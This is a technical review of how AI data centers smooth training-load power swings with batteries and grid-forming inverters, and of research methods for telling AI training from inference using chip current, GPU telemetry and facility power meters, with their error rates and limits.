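Tesla sells its Megapack, a container-sized battery with built-in inverters, for use beside data centers. *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025), Tesla's presentation to ERCOT, lists smoothing AI training loads among the Megapack's uses and gives the Megapack 2 XL a rating of 2 MW and 4 MWh.

The example job would need ten of these units, because its storage has to charge at 19.5 MW. They would hold 40 MWh, about 21,000 times the energy of one cycle. Softening the 80 MW stop would take 40 units holding 160 MWh, 30 times the energy needed. In both cases, the number of units depends on how much power each can handle, and most of their energy capacity goes unused.

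An operator can use the battery's spare energy capacity for other purposes. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe Tesla's proposal for using it during voltage faults. When a facility's UPS disconnects from the grid, the battery starts charging at the rate the facility was drawing power, so the load on the grid hardly changes. A half-full 200 MWh battery could draw as much power as the example job for a little over an hour, or reduce that draw gradually. The battery can also supply the site during peak demand, but energy used for one purpose is not available for another.

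Such a battery costs far more than smoothing the cycle alone would justify. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite prices of $38–80 million for a 100 MW battery with two hours of storage and $76–157 million for one with four hours.

The best-known examples are at xAI's campuses in Memphis. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reports 150 MW of Megapacks at the first site, alongside 150 MW of grid supply. If they are Megapack 2 XLs, there are 75 of them, holding 300 MWh. The article describes them as backup for outages and periods of high demand, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues present them as xAI's way of handling power swings during training. They could serve both purposes. More Megapacks were arriving at the second site in November 2025. Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) puts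 that purchase at $375 million.

### Grid-forming inverters

A battery supplies direct current, so it needs an inverter to connect to the grid. Most inverters are grid-following, meaning they measure the grid's voltage and adjust their current to match it. A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage and frequency. When a nearby load rises, the inverter's current rises without a controller having to measure the change and send a command.

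In *Megapack Grid-Forming* (2025), Mohammadpour and Walinga of Tesla describe an inverter that imitates a rotating generator. Software calculates how a heavy rotor would slow or speed up as the load changed, and sets the voltage and frequency to match. The inverter responds within one cycle of the grid's alternating current, or 17 milliseconds. Even a full 17-millisecond delay would leave only about 1.8 MW of the example job's 1 Hz component unsmoothed, compared with 10.5 MW for a 100-millisecond delay. The 1.8 MW figure is a best case, because the grid and the inverter share each change in load.

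The same delay would double a fluctuation at 30 Hz, the highest frequency Tesla gives for training loads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla targets AI data centers with Megapack as grid strain fears grow*. A site with strong fluctuations near 30 Hz would still need faster storage near the chips.

Grid-forming inverters can also support the grid's voltage and keep a site running when the grid fails. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) simulated a data center with eight coordinated battery units whose output followed the changes in power during training and checkpoints. When the voltage dropped on one of the three phases, the batteries provided reactive power to support it. After the grid disconnected, they kept the site supplied at a stable voltage and frequency.

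Voltage support matters most where the grid is weak. Mughees and colleagues simulated a 1 GW data center and reduced the grid's short-circuit capacity, a measure of how firmly it holds its voltage, from 6 to 2 gigavolt-amperes. The damping ratio of the main voltage oscillation fell from 23% to 15%. The system stayed stable, but disturbances took longer to fade.

Engineers can place the battery beside the load or use a back-to-back layout, which routes all the site's power through a pair of converters with the battery between them. FlexGen's *Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Data Centers* compares the back-to-back layout with two others. This layout gives the operator tight control over what the grid supplies, but all the power passes through both converters. If together they lost 2–4%, as a UPS does, the example job would waste 1.8–3.6 MW, several times the loss from storage that handles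 only the swing. *Grid-Forming AI Data Centers* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 100 MW site with grid-forming control of back-to-back converters. The design supports the grid by adjusting the computing load as well as the battery.

### Dividing the work between capacitors and batteries

*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) argues that no single type of storage suits a training load, because its slow changes require a lot of energy and its fast ones require a quick response. The usual solution is to filter the load signal, send the slow part to a battery and leave the rest to supercapacitors. With a simple filter set at 0.1 Hz, the battery would handle a tenth of the example job's 1 Hz component, and the energy passing through the battery would fall from 164 to about 16 MWh a day.

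The storage can also target load swings at the frequencies where the grid is most vulnerable. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) simulated a system that kept a data center's demand mostly between 120 and 130 MW. Suppressing swings near 0.5 Hz, the frequency of a vulnerable oscillation mode in the grid, stabilized the grid's frequency more than smoothing the load in general. Tuning a controller this way requires knowledge of the local modes, which change as power plants switch on and off.

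### Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA's combined design

Choukse and colleagues instead propose using rack storage to smooth the cyclic power swings, and the GPUs' own ramp limits and power floors to handle starts, stops and any event that exhausts the storage. They recommend adding a large site battery for future training clusters.

Cost is the main reason. Covering the example job's ramp with rack storage would take 3,800 watt-hours per rack, compared with 1.4 watt-hours for the cycle. If the GPUs burned the 5.3 MWh instead, each stop would cost about $320 in electricity at $60 per MWh. A planned start loses only some computing time while the GPUs' power limits rise.

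Choukse and colleagues justify this by saying that starts and stops are rare. A large job may fail often, however. If the example job stopped about every half hour, as Meta's failure rate would imply, and every stop required the full ramp, the GPUs would burn about 250 MWh a day, worth about $15,000. Filler would use as much energy to hold the load at 100 MW all day, so an operator with frequent failures would have a stronger case for a site battery.

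The storage and the GPUs also have to exchange information about the storage's state of charge. If the example job's chips went idle during a checkpoint, each would draw 695 W less than the job's average. An empty 65 J capacitor would fill in less than a tenth of a second, and the load on the grid would then drop unless the GPUs had already started burning power.

Choukse and colleagues report no test of the last part of the design, a backstop monitoring system that would slow the job or disconnect load if a dangerous frequency appeared.

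Its main difficulty is timing, because separating frequencies 0.1 Hz apart takes about ten seconds of data. If a job began cycling exactly at a grid mode of 0.6 Hz with 3% damping, the grid's oscillation would reach two thirds of its final size in that time. A shorter record would give an earlier but less precise warning. The first response could still be small, since slowing the job by 5% would eventually reduce the oscillation by nearly half.

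### How much measured performance is public

Most of the evidence for storage comes from simulations. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* found that researchers had tested grid-forming site batteries and supercapacitor systems only in simulation, though some of the battery simulations used measured GPU power. It also found that rack-level buffers had reached the hardware prototype stage. Choukse and colleagues simulated their storage too, using a power record from a real training job.

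According to the review, the safety margin in these simulations is unknown because nobody has validated the facility models behind them. Wrong assumptions about the cycle could also cause a large error. The example job needs anywhere from 6.8 MJ to 113 MJ of storage, depending on whether the swing is 30 or 80 MW and whether an iteration takes 1 or 6.2 seconds. An engineer would need a record of the actual job, or a generous margin, before ordering equipment.

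NVIDIA's power-shelf test and the Stanford prototype provide measurements from real hardware, but only at the scale of a rack or less. Grid-forming batteries have a long record on public grids. Tesla (2026) lists 3.2 GW of its own in operation, including a 150 MW battery at Hornsdale in Australia. Those projects show that the inverters work at large scale, but not how well they smooth a training job. Public accounts of the xAI campuses cover the batteries' capacity and price. A convincing field test would switch the smoothing on and off during a single job and compare the synchrophasor records from the grid connection.

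## Telling training from inference by measuring a single chip

A sensor on a single chip measures power before capacitors and batteries change the load and other machines on the site add to it, so it offers the best conditions for telling training from inference. Three studies from 2026 tested this on NVIDIA GPUs. They achieved very high detection rates, but relied on signals that mostly disappear from the load measured at a facility's meter.

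### How a program learns to recognize a workload

The method is older than the interest in monitoring AI. Nazor, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads*, collected 255 power traces from 13 supercomputer workloads on four hardware platforms and showed that a short signature could capture each workload's behavior. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, wanted to help administrators catch people who misused a supercomputer, for instance to mine cryptocurrency. They did the work between 2015 and 2017, and later studies follow much the same steps:

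1. They ran known programs about 50 times each on a rack of 36 servers and recorded the rack's current 120 times a second. Every recording therefore had a label, the name of the program.
2. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and put the windows in groups of four.
3. They reduced each group to a list of numbers, called features, that describe the shape of the curve.
4. They trained a random forest on the labeled features. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the current varies by more than a certain amount, and then votes for a program. The program with the most votes wins.

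The forest recognized six of ten programs well when each ran alone, but it confused programs whose current was nearly constant. Copos and Peisert added recordings together to imitate a shared rack, and average accuracy fell as the number of programs rose. Programs that drew a lot of power remained easier to find, and the forest still identified one of them about 93% of the time with ten others running.

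Later work repeated the approach on other hardware. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, measured a single server's power at the wall socket. They reached an F1 score of 98% on one version of a set of test programs and 85% on another. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of cases detected. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used a minute of data from seven GPU sensors, including power, to identify which of 26 neural network designs a job was training. Their best accuracy was 93%, but accuracy was about ten percentage points lower in a job's first minute, possibly because loading data looks similar whatever the network. All their labeled jobs were training runs, so their data could not be used to test whether training differs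 from inference.

A forest with hundreds of trees can memorize its examples, so researchers have to test it on data it has not seen. Testing it on new windows from the same recordings is not enough. A five-minute recording contains 60 five-second windows. If 48 of them are randomly assigned to the training data and 12 to the test, nearly every test window will have a training window recorded within seconds of it, from the same job on the same warm chip. The forest could then score well by recognizing the recording instead of the type of work.

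Researchers avoid this by putting related windows in the same group. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the groups into five parts, train the classifier on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Grouping windows by run tests whether the classifier can recognize a new run of a familiar program, while grouping them by language model tests whether it can recognize training on an unfamiliar model, which is closer to what an inspector would face.

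### A current probe on one H200

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded its current ten million times a second. They tested 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters) and gradient accumulation. They also tested 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU. They recorded ten five-second traces of each model-task combination and each non-AI workload, 930 in total.

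The classifier used 30 features. Twenty-two described the frequency spectrum, including the share of the signal in each of 14 bands between 20 Hz and 8 MHz. The other eight described timing, such as how often the activity repeated and how much of the window was quiet. None depended on the size of the current, so the classifier could not learn that training draws more power. One random forest identified traces that came from AI work, and a second separated training from inference.

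The forests classified 97% of traces correctly when tested on models they had not seen. Always answering "training" would have been right for 55%, because 510 of the 930 traces came from training. The average F1 score over the three classes was 0.955.

Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, a step that inference doesn't have. Unlike the forward and backward passes, the update does little arithmetic. It has to read and rewrite every parameter, so Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit it. During the update, the current briefly fluctuates less, and the remaining fluctuation shifts toward lower frequencies.

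The quiet moment lasts roughly 23 milliseconds on an H200 for a model with 8 billion parameters stored in two-byte numbers. For each parameter, a common type of optimizer reads four numbers (the parameter, its gradient and two running averages) and writes back three. That adds up to 112 GB of memory traffic, which the H200 moves at 4.8 TB per second.

Almost all of the signal lay below 20 kHz, and the stages of an iteration differed most clearly below 200 Hz. Accuracy was still 95% when the researchers cut the data from the probe's full sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second.

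Some choices in the experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. Each trace contained a single workload running in a loop, and every training trace included at least one complete optimizer update. With the 6.2-second iterations estimated for Meta's run, about a fifth of five-second windows would contain no update at all. The inference traces contained only prefill, although decode takes up most of the time in many services. Because all the traces came from one GPU, they give no evidence about other chips.

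### Nine signals from nine kinds of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a much wider range of hardware but sampled it much less often. Once a second, they recorded nine signals from telemetry, the readings a GPU takes of itself: power, temperature, processor use, memory-system activity, memory occupied, two clock speeds, and data traffic into and out of the chip.

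Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including 36 of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers calculated 166 features for each 30-second window and used a random forest to classify the window as training or not. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time.

The test put all windows from a run in either the training data or the test data, but it could split runs of the same workload between the two. Workloads had almost nine runs each on average, so most test runs had other runs of the same workload in the training data. This overlap seems to have raised accuracy only a little, since average accuracy was still 97.6% when the researchers held out one ordinary workload at a time.

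The false-alarm rate was 3.06%. On a chip that never trains, that would mean about 3.7 false alarms an hour if an inspector checked every half-minute window. If only 10 of 1,000 chips were training, a single check of each chip would correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 30, so three quarters of the flags would be false. Both estimates assume that errors are spread evenly across workloads, but a service that resembles training could cause most of them.

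Only one of the nine signals is power, so the 98.2% figure does not show how well power alone would work. Memory use is an obvious additional clue, because training has to store gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which inference doesn't need, but a power meter doesn't measure memory use directly.

The features also had to describe changes over time. In a separate test on an H100, the researchers compared how many operations different workloads performed for each byte moved to or from memory. About 35% of 286 non-training workload settings fell within the range for training. Many of them would therefore be mistaken for training if judged by a single average of how hard the chip works, even with no other load mixed in.

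The classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar chips depended on how many types it had learned from. A classifier trained on one type of data center GPU was more than 90% accurate on other data center types. One trained on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data center GPUs, which is worse than chance, probably because the same reading means different things on different chips. For example, 5 GB of occupied memory nearly fills the 6 GB laptop GPU but is a small part of the H200's 141 GB.

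Training the classifier on eight GPU types and testing it on the ninth gave more than 99% accuracy in every case. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a regulator could train one classifier on varied hardware and use it on GPUs it had never sampled. That conclusion is reasonable for NVIDIA chips running similar programs. But many of the same programs ran on several GPU types, so the training data already covered much of the work run on the ninth. The study did not include AMD chips, Google's TPUs, or inference services handling many users at once.

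In both this study and Gargiulo and Kulp's, deliberately disguised training lowered some detection rates, in the hardest cases to less than half.

### Learning only the declared work

A classifier needs labeled examples of training, and it may fail on a chip or workload unlike those examples. The alternative is to record only the work an operator has declared and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this in November 2026 with a current probe on an H200. The 23.4 hours of recordings used a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling.

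The check used an isolation forest, which needs no labels. It cuts the space of recorded examples at random until each example is separated from the rest. Unusual examples take fewer cuts to separate than typical ones, which lie close together. A new window gets a high score if it falls where few cuts were needed.

To set the check's threshold, Kimpson scored separate recordings of decode and idling and chose the score that 5% of their windows exceeded. Each window lasted five seconds, and a new one started every second. An alarm began when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

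The test day contained 192 episodes of training during declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Four were cut short by the end of a recording and did not count. The check detected all the other 188, typically three seconds after training began. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode started, so only 141 episodes triggered a new alarm.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, however, and spent only 28 minutes on decode and none on prefill. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when

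λ = 3.0 ÷ T

For the 0.475 hours of decode, the upper bound is 6.3 false alarms an hour, so the data cannot rule out one every ten minutes on a GPU that is busy answering requests.

Kimpson also trained a classifier on labeled recordings from the same GPU and ran it on the same test day.

| Test | Classifier | Check against declared work |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from | Labeled training, inference and non-AI work | Declared work only |
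| Training episodes found | 188 of 188 | 188 of 188 |
| False alarms in 0.475 hours of decode | 3 | 0 |
| False alarms in 8.35 hours of idling | 0 | 1 |
| Share of time in alarm during undeclared non-AI work | 0% | 99.8% |
| Meaning of an alarm | Probably training | Something undeclared |

The two methods found training equally well, and their false-alarm counts are too small to show whether one is better. The real difference, in the last two rows, is that the check against declared work reacts to any undeclared program. It therefore suits an agreement that requires the operator to declare everything. A classifier is more useful when the operator may run anything except training.

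The study also showed that a classifier can mistake ordinary inference for training. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published traces. The version trained only on their ordinary traces flagged 2.4% of the new prefill windows as training, while the version also trained on examples of disguised training flagged all of them.

This is surprising, because prefill was the only kind of inference in the original data. The new recordings came from a far smaller model and a different measuring setup. The rebuilt classifier was also less accurate than the original, at 91% on the original traces, so rebuilding it may have contributed to the failure. Even so, both versions had learned to recognize inference but gave opposite results on the same prefill, which their accuracy on the original traces would not have predicted.

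Checking against declared work has a related weakness because it depends on complete recordings. When Kimpson left prefill out, the check flagged every prefill window, which is easy to notice. The mistake was harder to notice when idling was missing from the recordings used to build the forest but present in those used to set the threshold. Idling then looked unusual and received high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.63 to 0.79. At that threshold, the check missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

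A broken monitor could therefore lead an inspector to conclude that a facility isn't training. The inspector can check for this by running a known training job and seeing whether the monitor flags it. In such a test, the working version flagged all the windows and the broken one flagged 0.17% of them.

The recordings also have to cover more than one day. In a rough trial with only four minutes of decode as the reference, the check flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode from other days, although the declared work had not changed. A commercial service with many models and changing demand would need a much larger set of recordings, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

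### Why the results do not carry over to a facility

The chip-level studies use largely different signals from those a facility meter records. All of Gargiulo and Kulp's frequency bands start at 20 Hz or above. Kimpson and colleagues, who designed a detector for facility meters, expect such a meter to take about ten readings a second, which is too few to capture anything above 5 Hz. Only the timing features, such as how often the activity repeats, have a clear counterpart in facility-meter data.

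A faster meter would not recover much of the missing signal, because server power supplies smooth out most of it. Even without that smoothing, the fast patterns of different chips would tend to cancel, since at 1 kHz a timing difference of half a millisecond puts two chips exactly out of step.

The optimizer update also becomes much shorter in a large job, because developers commonly divide the work among the GPUs. If 16,384 H100s split the update of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model equally, each would update about 25 million parameters. By the same calculation as before, that would take about 0.1 milliseconds instead of 23.

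A facility meter can record the rise and fall in power with each training iteration, but this signal is nearly absent from a single chip. A GPU training alone has no communication phase because it has no other GPUs to exchange gradients with. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle on a single, fully loaded A100 changed its draw of about 370 W by only a few watts. In the example job, each chip's share of the load falls by 300 W in every iteration. A single-chip test could therefore underestimate how visible a large job's iterations are at the meter and overestimate how visible everything else is. Rahman and Tajdari included training on up to eight GPUs, but always within one server.

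Power measured away from the chip includes other equipment, which makes the chip's signal harder to read. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's own power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. Even with one GPU in one computer, the best straight-line fit between the two was typically off by 38 W for ordinary workloads. A facility meter adds up the power of thousands of servers that may be running different jobs. Such a mix lowered Copos and Peisert's accuracy even on a single rack.

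An inspector could avoid the meter's limits by putting a probe on every chip, but the error rates would not apply to that setup either. If each of the example job's 100,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Requiring many chips to raise an alarm together would remove most of these if they occurred independently, and a large training job would still stand out because it would affect thousands of chips at once. But the prefill result suggests that chips running the same inference service could also raise false alarms together, and none of the three studies measured how often that would happen.

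## Detecting training from a facility's power meter

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues published a detector that searches a facility meter's readings for the rise and fall in power that each iteration of a large training run produces. In simulations, it detected nearly every large training run from five minutes of readings. By early December, nobody had published a test of the detector on power measured at a real facility.

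### The two cases to tell apart

The detector must determine whether a facility is running inference, as its operator has declared, or a large training run instead. In both cases, the main workload accounts for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 10%. These small jobs also produce weak spectral lines, so finding a line does not by itself show that the facility is running a large training run.

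The simulated training follows Ko and Zhu's load model, with cadences between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, which they considered too small and intermittent to matter for the grid, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own version from a constant load and three kinds of variation:

- **Decode** appears as random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz, because continuous batching changes the mix of requests at every step.
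- **Mixture-of-experts models** make the noise stronger and weaker over periods of about five seconds.
- **Prefill** adds pulses of 0.1 seconds at random times, about one every 12.5 seconds.

The decode noise is deliberately strong, with a standard deviation of 40% of peak power around a constant load of 50%. The simulated meter takes 20 readings a second for 300 seconds, each with a small random error. It measures the chips' power draw directly. Separate tests cover slower meters and electrical filtering.

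### Why the cadence drifts

Small random differences between iterations widen a job's spectral line without moving its center, but persistent slowdowns shift the center to a lower frequency. An iteration can't finish until the slowest GPU does, so one faulty part slows the whole job. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies in which busy CPUs, overheated GPUs and congested network links cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, and some slowdowns lasted for an entire job. A 20% drop in training speed would move the example job's line from 1 to 0.8 Hz.

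The simulation represents drift by multiplying the job's base cadence by a factor g, which changes slightly at each iteration:

g_i − 1 = 0.98 × (g_{i−1} − 1) + ε_i

Here ε_i is a small random number. Each deviation shrinks by 2% per iteration, so it fades over about 50 iterations, or 50 seconds at 1 Hz. The researchers measure the drift by the standard deviation of the cadence, which they varied from 0 to 1.5 Hz.

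A conventional search looks for a peak at one fixed frequency. The spectral matched filter that Kimpson and colleagues used for comparison averages the spectra of 51-second segments, then divides the highest peak by the median level. A steady cadence puts most of its energy into a few of the filter's frequency bins, which are about 0.02 Hz wide, but one that wanders by 0.1 Hz either way spreads the same energy over about ten bins, which lowers the peak toward the background level.

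A second test, the multitaper F-test, detects a wave that keeps its timing throughout the record. Ordinary variation between iterations is enough to make the test fail, even when the cadence doesn't drift.

### Following the line

The new detector, called a Viterbi tracker after the algorithm that finds the best path, uses a method that engineers developed for passive sonar. *Hidden Markov model tracking of continuous gravitational waves from a neutron star* (2016) applied the method to a similar problem in astronomy, where the frequency of a neutron star's signal can drift as the star's spin rate wanders.

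1. The program subtracts the record's average power and cuts the record into 16-second frames. A new frame starts every 8 seconds, so 300 seconds give 36 overlapping frames.
2. It computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame gives bins 0.0625 Hz wide, and 23 of them lie in the search band of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.
3. It divides the power in each bin by the median for that frame's search band and takes the natural logarithm. The result, called contrast, is 0 for a bin at the median and 2.3 for one ten times as strong. If all fluctuations grow together, the median grows with them and the contrast stays the same.
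4. It looks for the path through the frames, with one bin per frame, that collects the most contrast. Each bin of movement between frames costs one unit.
5. It divides the path's total by the number of frames and compares the result with a threshold.

The score is therefore

V = (1 ÷ N) × max [Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}|]

where N is the number of frames, k_j is the bin chosen in frame j, L is the contrast and λ is the cost of movement, set to 1. The maximum is over all possible paths.

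The movement penalty separates a drifting line from noise. The path can follow a line that drifts by one bin per frame, or about 0.008 Hz per second, if the line is strong enough. A jump from 0.5 to 1 Hz crosses eight bins and adds a penalty of eight units, so a single peak would have to be about 3,000 times as strong as the bin the path left to justify the jump by itself.

There are 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹. Dynamic programming makes the search manageable because the best path to any bin must extend the best path to some bin in the previous frame. The program therefore stores only 23 paths at a time, and the whole search takes about 18,500 comparisons.

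To illustrate the calculation with invented power values, suppose the example job speeds up from about 0.94 to 1.06 Hz over three frames and the search covers only three bins.

| | 0.9375 Hz | 1.0000 Hz | 1.0625 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1: power | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Frame 1: contrast | 1.8 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Frame 1: best total | 1.8 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Frame 2: power | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| Frame 2: contrast | −0.4 | 2.3 | 0 |
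| Frame 2: best total | 1.4 | 3.1 | −0.2 |
| Frame 3: power | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Frame 3: contrast | −0.7 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Frame 3: best total | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

A path can reach 1 Hz in frame 2 from any of the three bins. Arriving from 0.9375 Hz gives 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, staying at 1 Hz gives 0, and arriving from 1.0625 Hz gives −0.7 − 1 = −1.7. The program keeps the highest value, 0.8, and adds the new bin's contrast of 2.3 to get 3.1. Moving to 1.0625 Hz in frame 3 gives 3.1 − 1 + 2.1 = 4.2, the highest final total, so V is 4.2 ÷ 3 = 1.4. The best path that stays at one frequency totals only 2.3, for a score of about 0.8.

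Even a record that contains only noise has a best path. One simulated inference record scored 0.73 on a path that connected unrelated peaks. No formula gives the range of scores to expect when no large training run is present, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated many records without one and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded, about 0.91. A steady line passes this threshold if it is about 2.5 times the median level.

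### Detection rates in simulation

The researchers tested the methods on 200 records with a large training run and 200 without one, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The tracker detected every training run with a drift of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. The matched filter detected 98% without drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. The F-test never detected more than 3%.

They also built an approximation to the best possible test. It uses the average spectra of both kinds of facility, which nobody would know in advance at a real site. It detected every run at every level of drift, so the tracker's detection rate was never more than four percentage points lower.

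The largest drifts in the test are far larger than those in normal operation. For a job near 1 Hz, a drift of 0.4 Hz means its speed is routinely off by 40%. The 1 to 2% daily variation that Meta reported would move the example job's line by at most 0.02 Hz, about one bin of the matched filter. The simpler filter should therefore work nearly as well as the tracker on a healthy job, and the tracker's advantage is mostly on jobs with hardware or network trouble.

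The percentages are somewhat uncertain because they come from only 200 records of each kind. Although all 200 runs were detected, the true detection rate could be as low as 98.5%. The threshold allowed two false alarms in 200 records, so the true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.3 and 3.6%.

### Combining a day of readings

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a facility doing only permitted work would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive windows. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run, and calculate

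p = (1 + number of simulated scores at least as high) ÷ 5,001

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

They multiply the e values together as the windows arrive and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Without a large training run, each e averages about 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the monitoring lasts. A window that outscores all 5,000 simulated ones has an e of about 35, so two in a row are enough to raise the alarm after ten minutes. If each window only reached the top 1%, e would be 5 and the alarm would take five windows.

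In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms. When the researchers simulated operators who tried to hide their training, it still detected at least 87% of runs within a day.

The 0.1% limit holds only if false alarms in different windows are independent. A pump with a steady one-second cycle would break that assumption by raising the score of every window. Two windows could then be enough to wrongly accuse the operator of training, and watching for longer would make the mistaken result look more certain.

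### The minimum meter

The detector works on inexpensive power records with as few as two readings a second. Its detection rate stayed close to 100% at 20, 10, 5 and 2 readings a second, then fell to 33% at one. At one reading every two seconds, the tracker did no better than chance.

The averaging window matters as much as the sampling rate. At 20 readings a second, the tracker detected 94% of runs when each reading was averaged over half a second, but 32% when each was averaged over one second, which cancels a 1 Hz cycle. The minimum is therefore two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

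The method still works at two readings a second, even though their Nyquist limit is 1 Hz and half of the simulated cadences are higher. Aliasing makes those faster cycles appear at lower frequencies. A 1.3 Hz cycle, for example, shows up at 0.7 Hz, which is still inside the search band, and the tracker doesn't require the true frequency.

This does not work if the meter has a sharp anti-alias filter, which removes everything above the Nyquist limit before sampling. Such a meter would lose every cadence above 1 Hz and need at least 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band. Requiring five readings a second would avoid the problem, and synchrophasors easily meet that rate.

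Electrical equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the line. Removing half of the signal around the cadence lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points, but removing 90 to 100% of the signal in a broad band centered at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz lowered it to between 45 and 63%.

### Cadences below the search band

The search band covers the cadences in Ko and Zhu's model, but many real jobs may cycle below the band's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. According to answers published by NASPI, training cycles typically fall between 0.1 and 1 Hz. The estimates for Meta's run were 0.09 and 0.16 Hz, and the most common frequency in Dominion's records was 0.2 Hz.

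The tracker might still find such a job through the higher multiples of its cadence. If the example job ran at 0.2 Hz, its second component would lie at 0.4 Hz, inside the band, with an amplitude of 7.7 MW. But the multiples of a very slow job's cadence are close together. At 0.16 Hz they are less than three bins apart, so they would put power into nearly every bin and raise the median that the tracker uses to measure contrast. Kimpson and colleagues did not test jobs this slow.

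They note that longer frames can extend the band to lower frequencies. A frame containing 16 cycles at 0.16 Hz would last 100 seconds, and 36 half-overlapping frames would take about 31 minutes. That delay is small for a training run lasting months, but the tracker would follow rapid drift less well.

### How realistic the inference is

The test uses simulated power for both training and inference, but the training simulation is better supported because Ko and Zhu based their values on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues based the inference model on how serving software works, chose the amplitudes themselves, and have not checked the model against measured power.

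The threshold could be too low for a facility with less inference noise than the model assumes. The modelled noise makes training harder to detect by hiding its line, but it also hides the lines of the small permitted jobs. The model treats the site's inference as one serving system. A large site might have thousands, and their fast fluctuations would mostly cancel. With 3,000 independent systems, a rough calculation puts the line of one small fine-tuning job at about ten times the remaining inference noise in its bin. A steady line needs only 2.5 times the median level to pass the threshold, so permitted work could cause repeated false alarms.

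Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from the facility's own records, either from a period known to be free of training or from artificial records derived from the observed ones. The first option requires a source other than the power meter to establish what the facility was running during that period.

An agreement might also allow training below a certain size, but the tracker cannot measure a job's size, and the power draw gives only a loose limit on it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which appear in a power record.

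Measurements also cast some doubt on the assumption that inference has no regular cycle. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPU power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. Some of the inference runs kept a fixed number of requests in progress. Each group of requests started together and finished at about the same time, and then a new group started, so power rose and fell once per group.

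That cycle takes about as long as answering a request. At 50 tokens a second, a group of 128-token answers would take about 2.6 seconds, or a frequency of 0.39 Hz, which is inside the search band. Real users' requests vary, which should break up the pattern, so false alarms are more likely to come from equal batches that start together on many servers.

### Regular cycles without training

The tracker detects a regular cycle, whatever produces it. To demonstrate this, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model:

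- a full training step whose result the program throws away
- a program that calculates gradients but never updates a model
- a non-AI program that repeats at a similar rate
- a power controller that cycles at 0.4 Hz
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves at 0.9 Hz

They tested these loads on three classifiers. One combined the tracker's score with six other features, another combined it with seven, and the third used the shape of the power curve. In the simulation, all three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, but they also labeled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of records. Adding features therefore did not solve the problem. No classifier could distinguish the first load from real training by its power curve, because the two curves are identical.

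The result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur in practice. The researchers made three of the five loads by reusing or slightly altering their training model, so those three would be expected to resemble training. The result also does not measure how many real facilities contain such a load.

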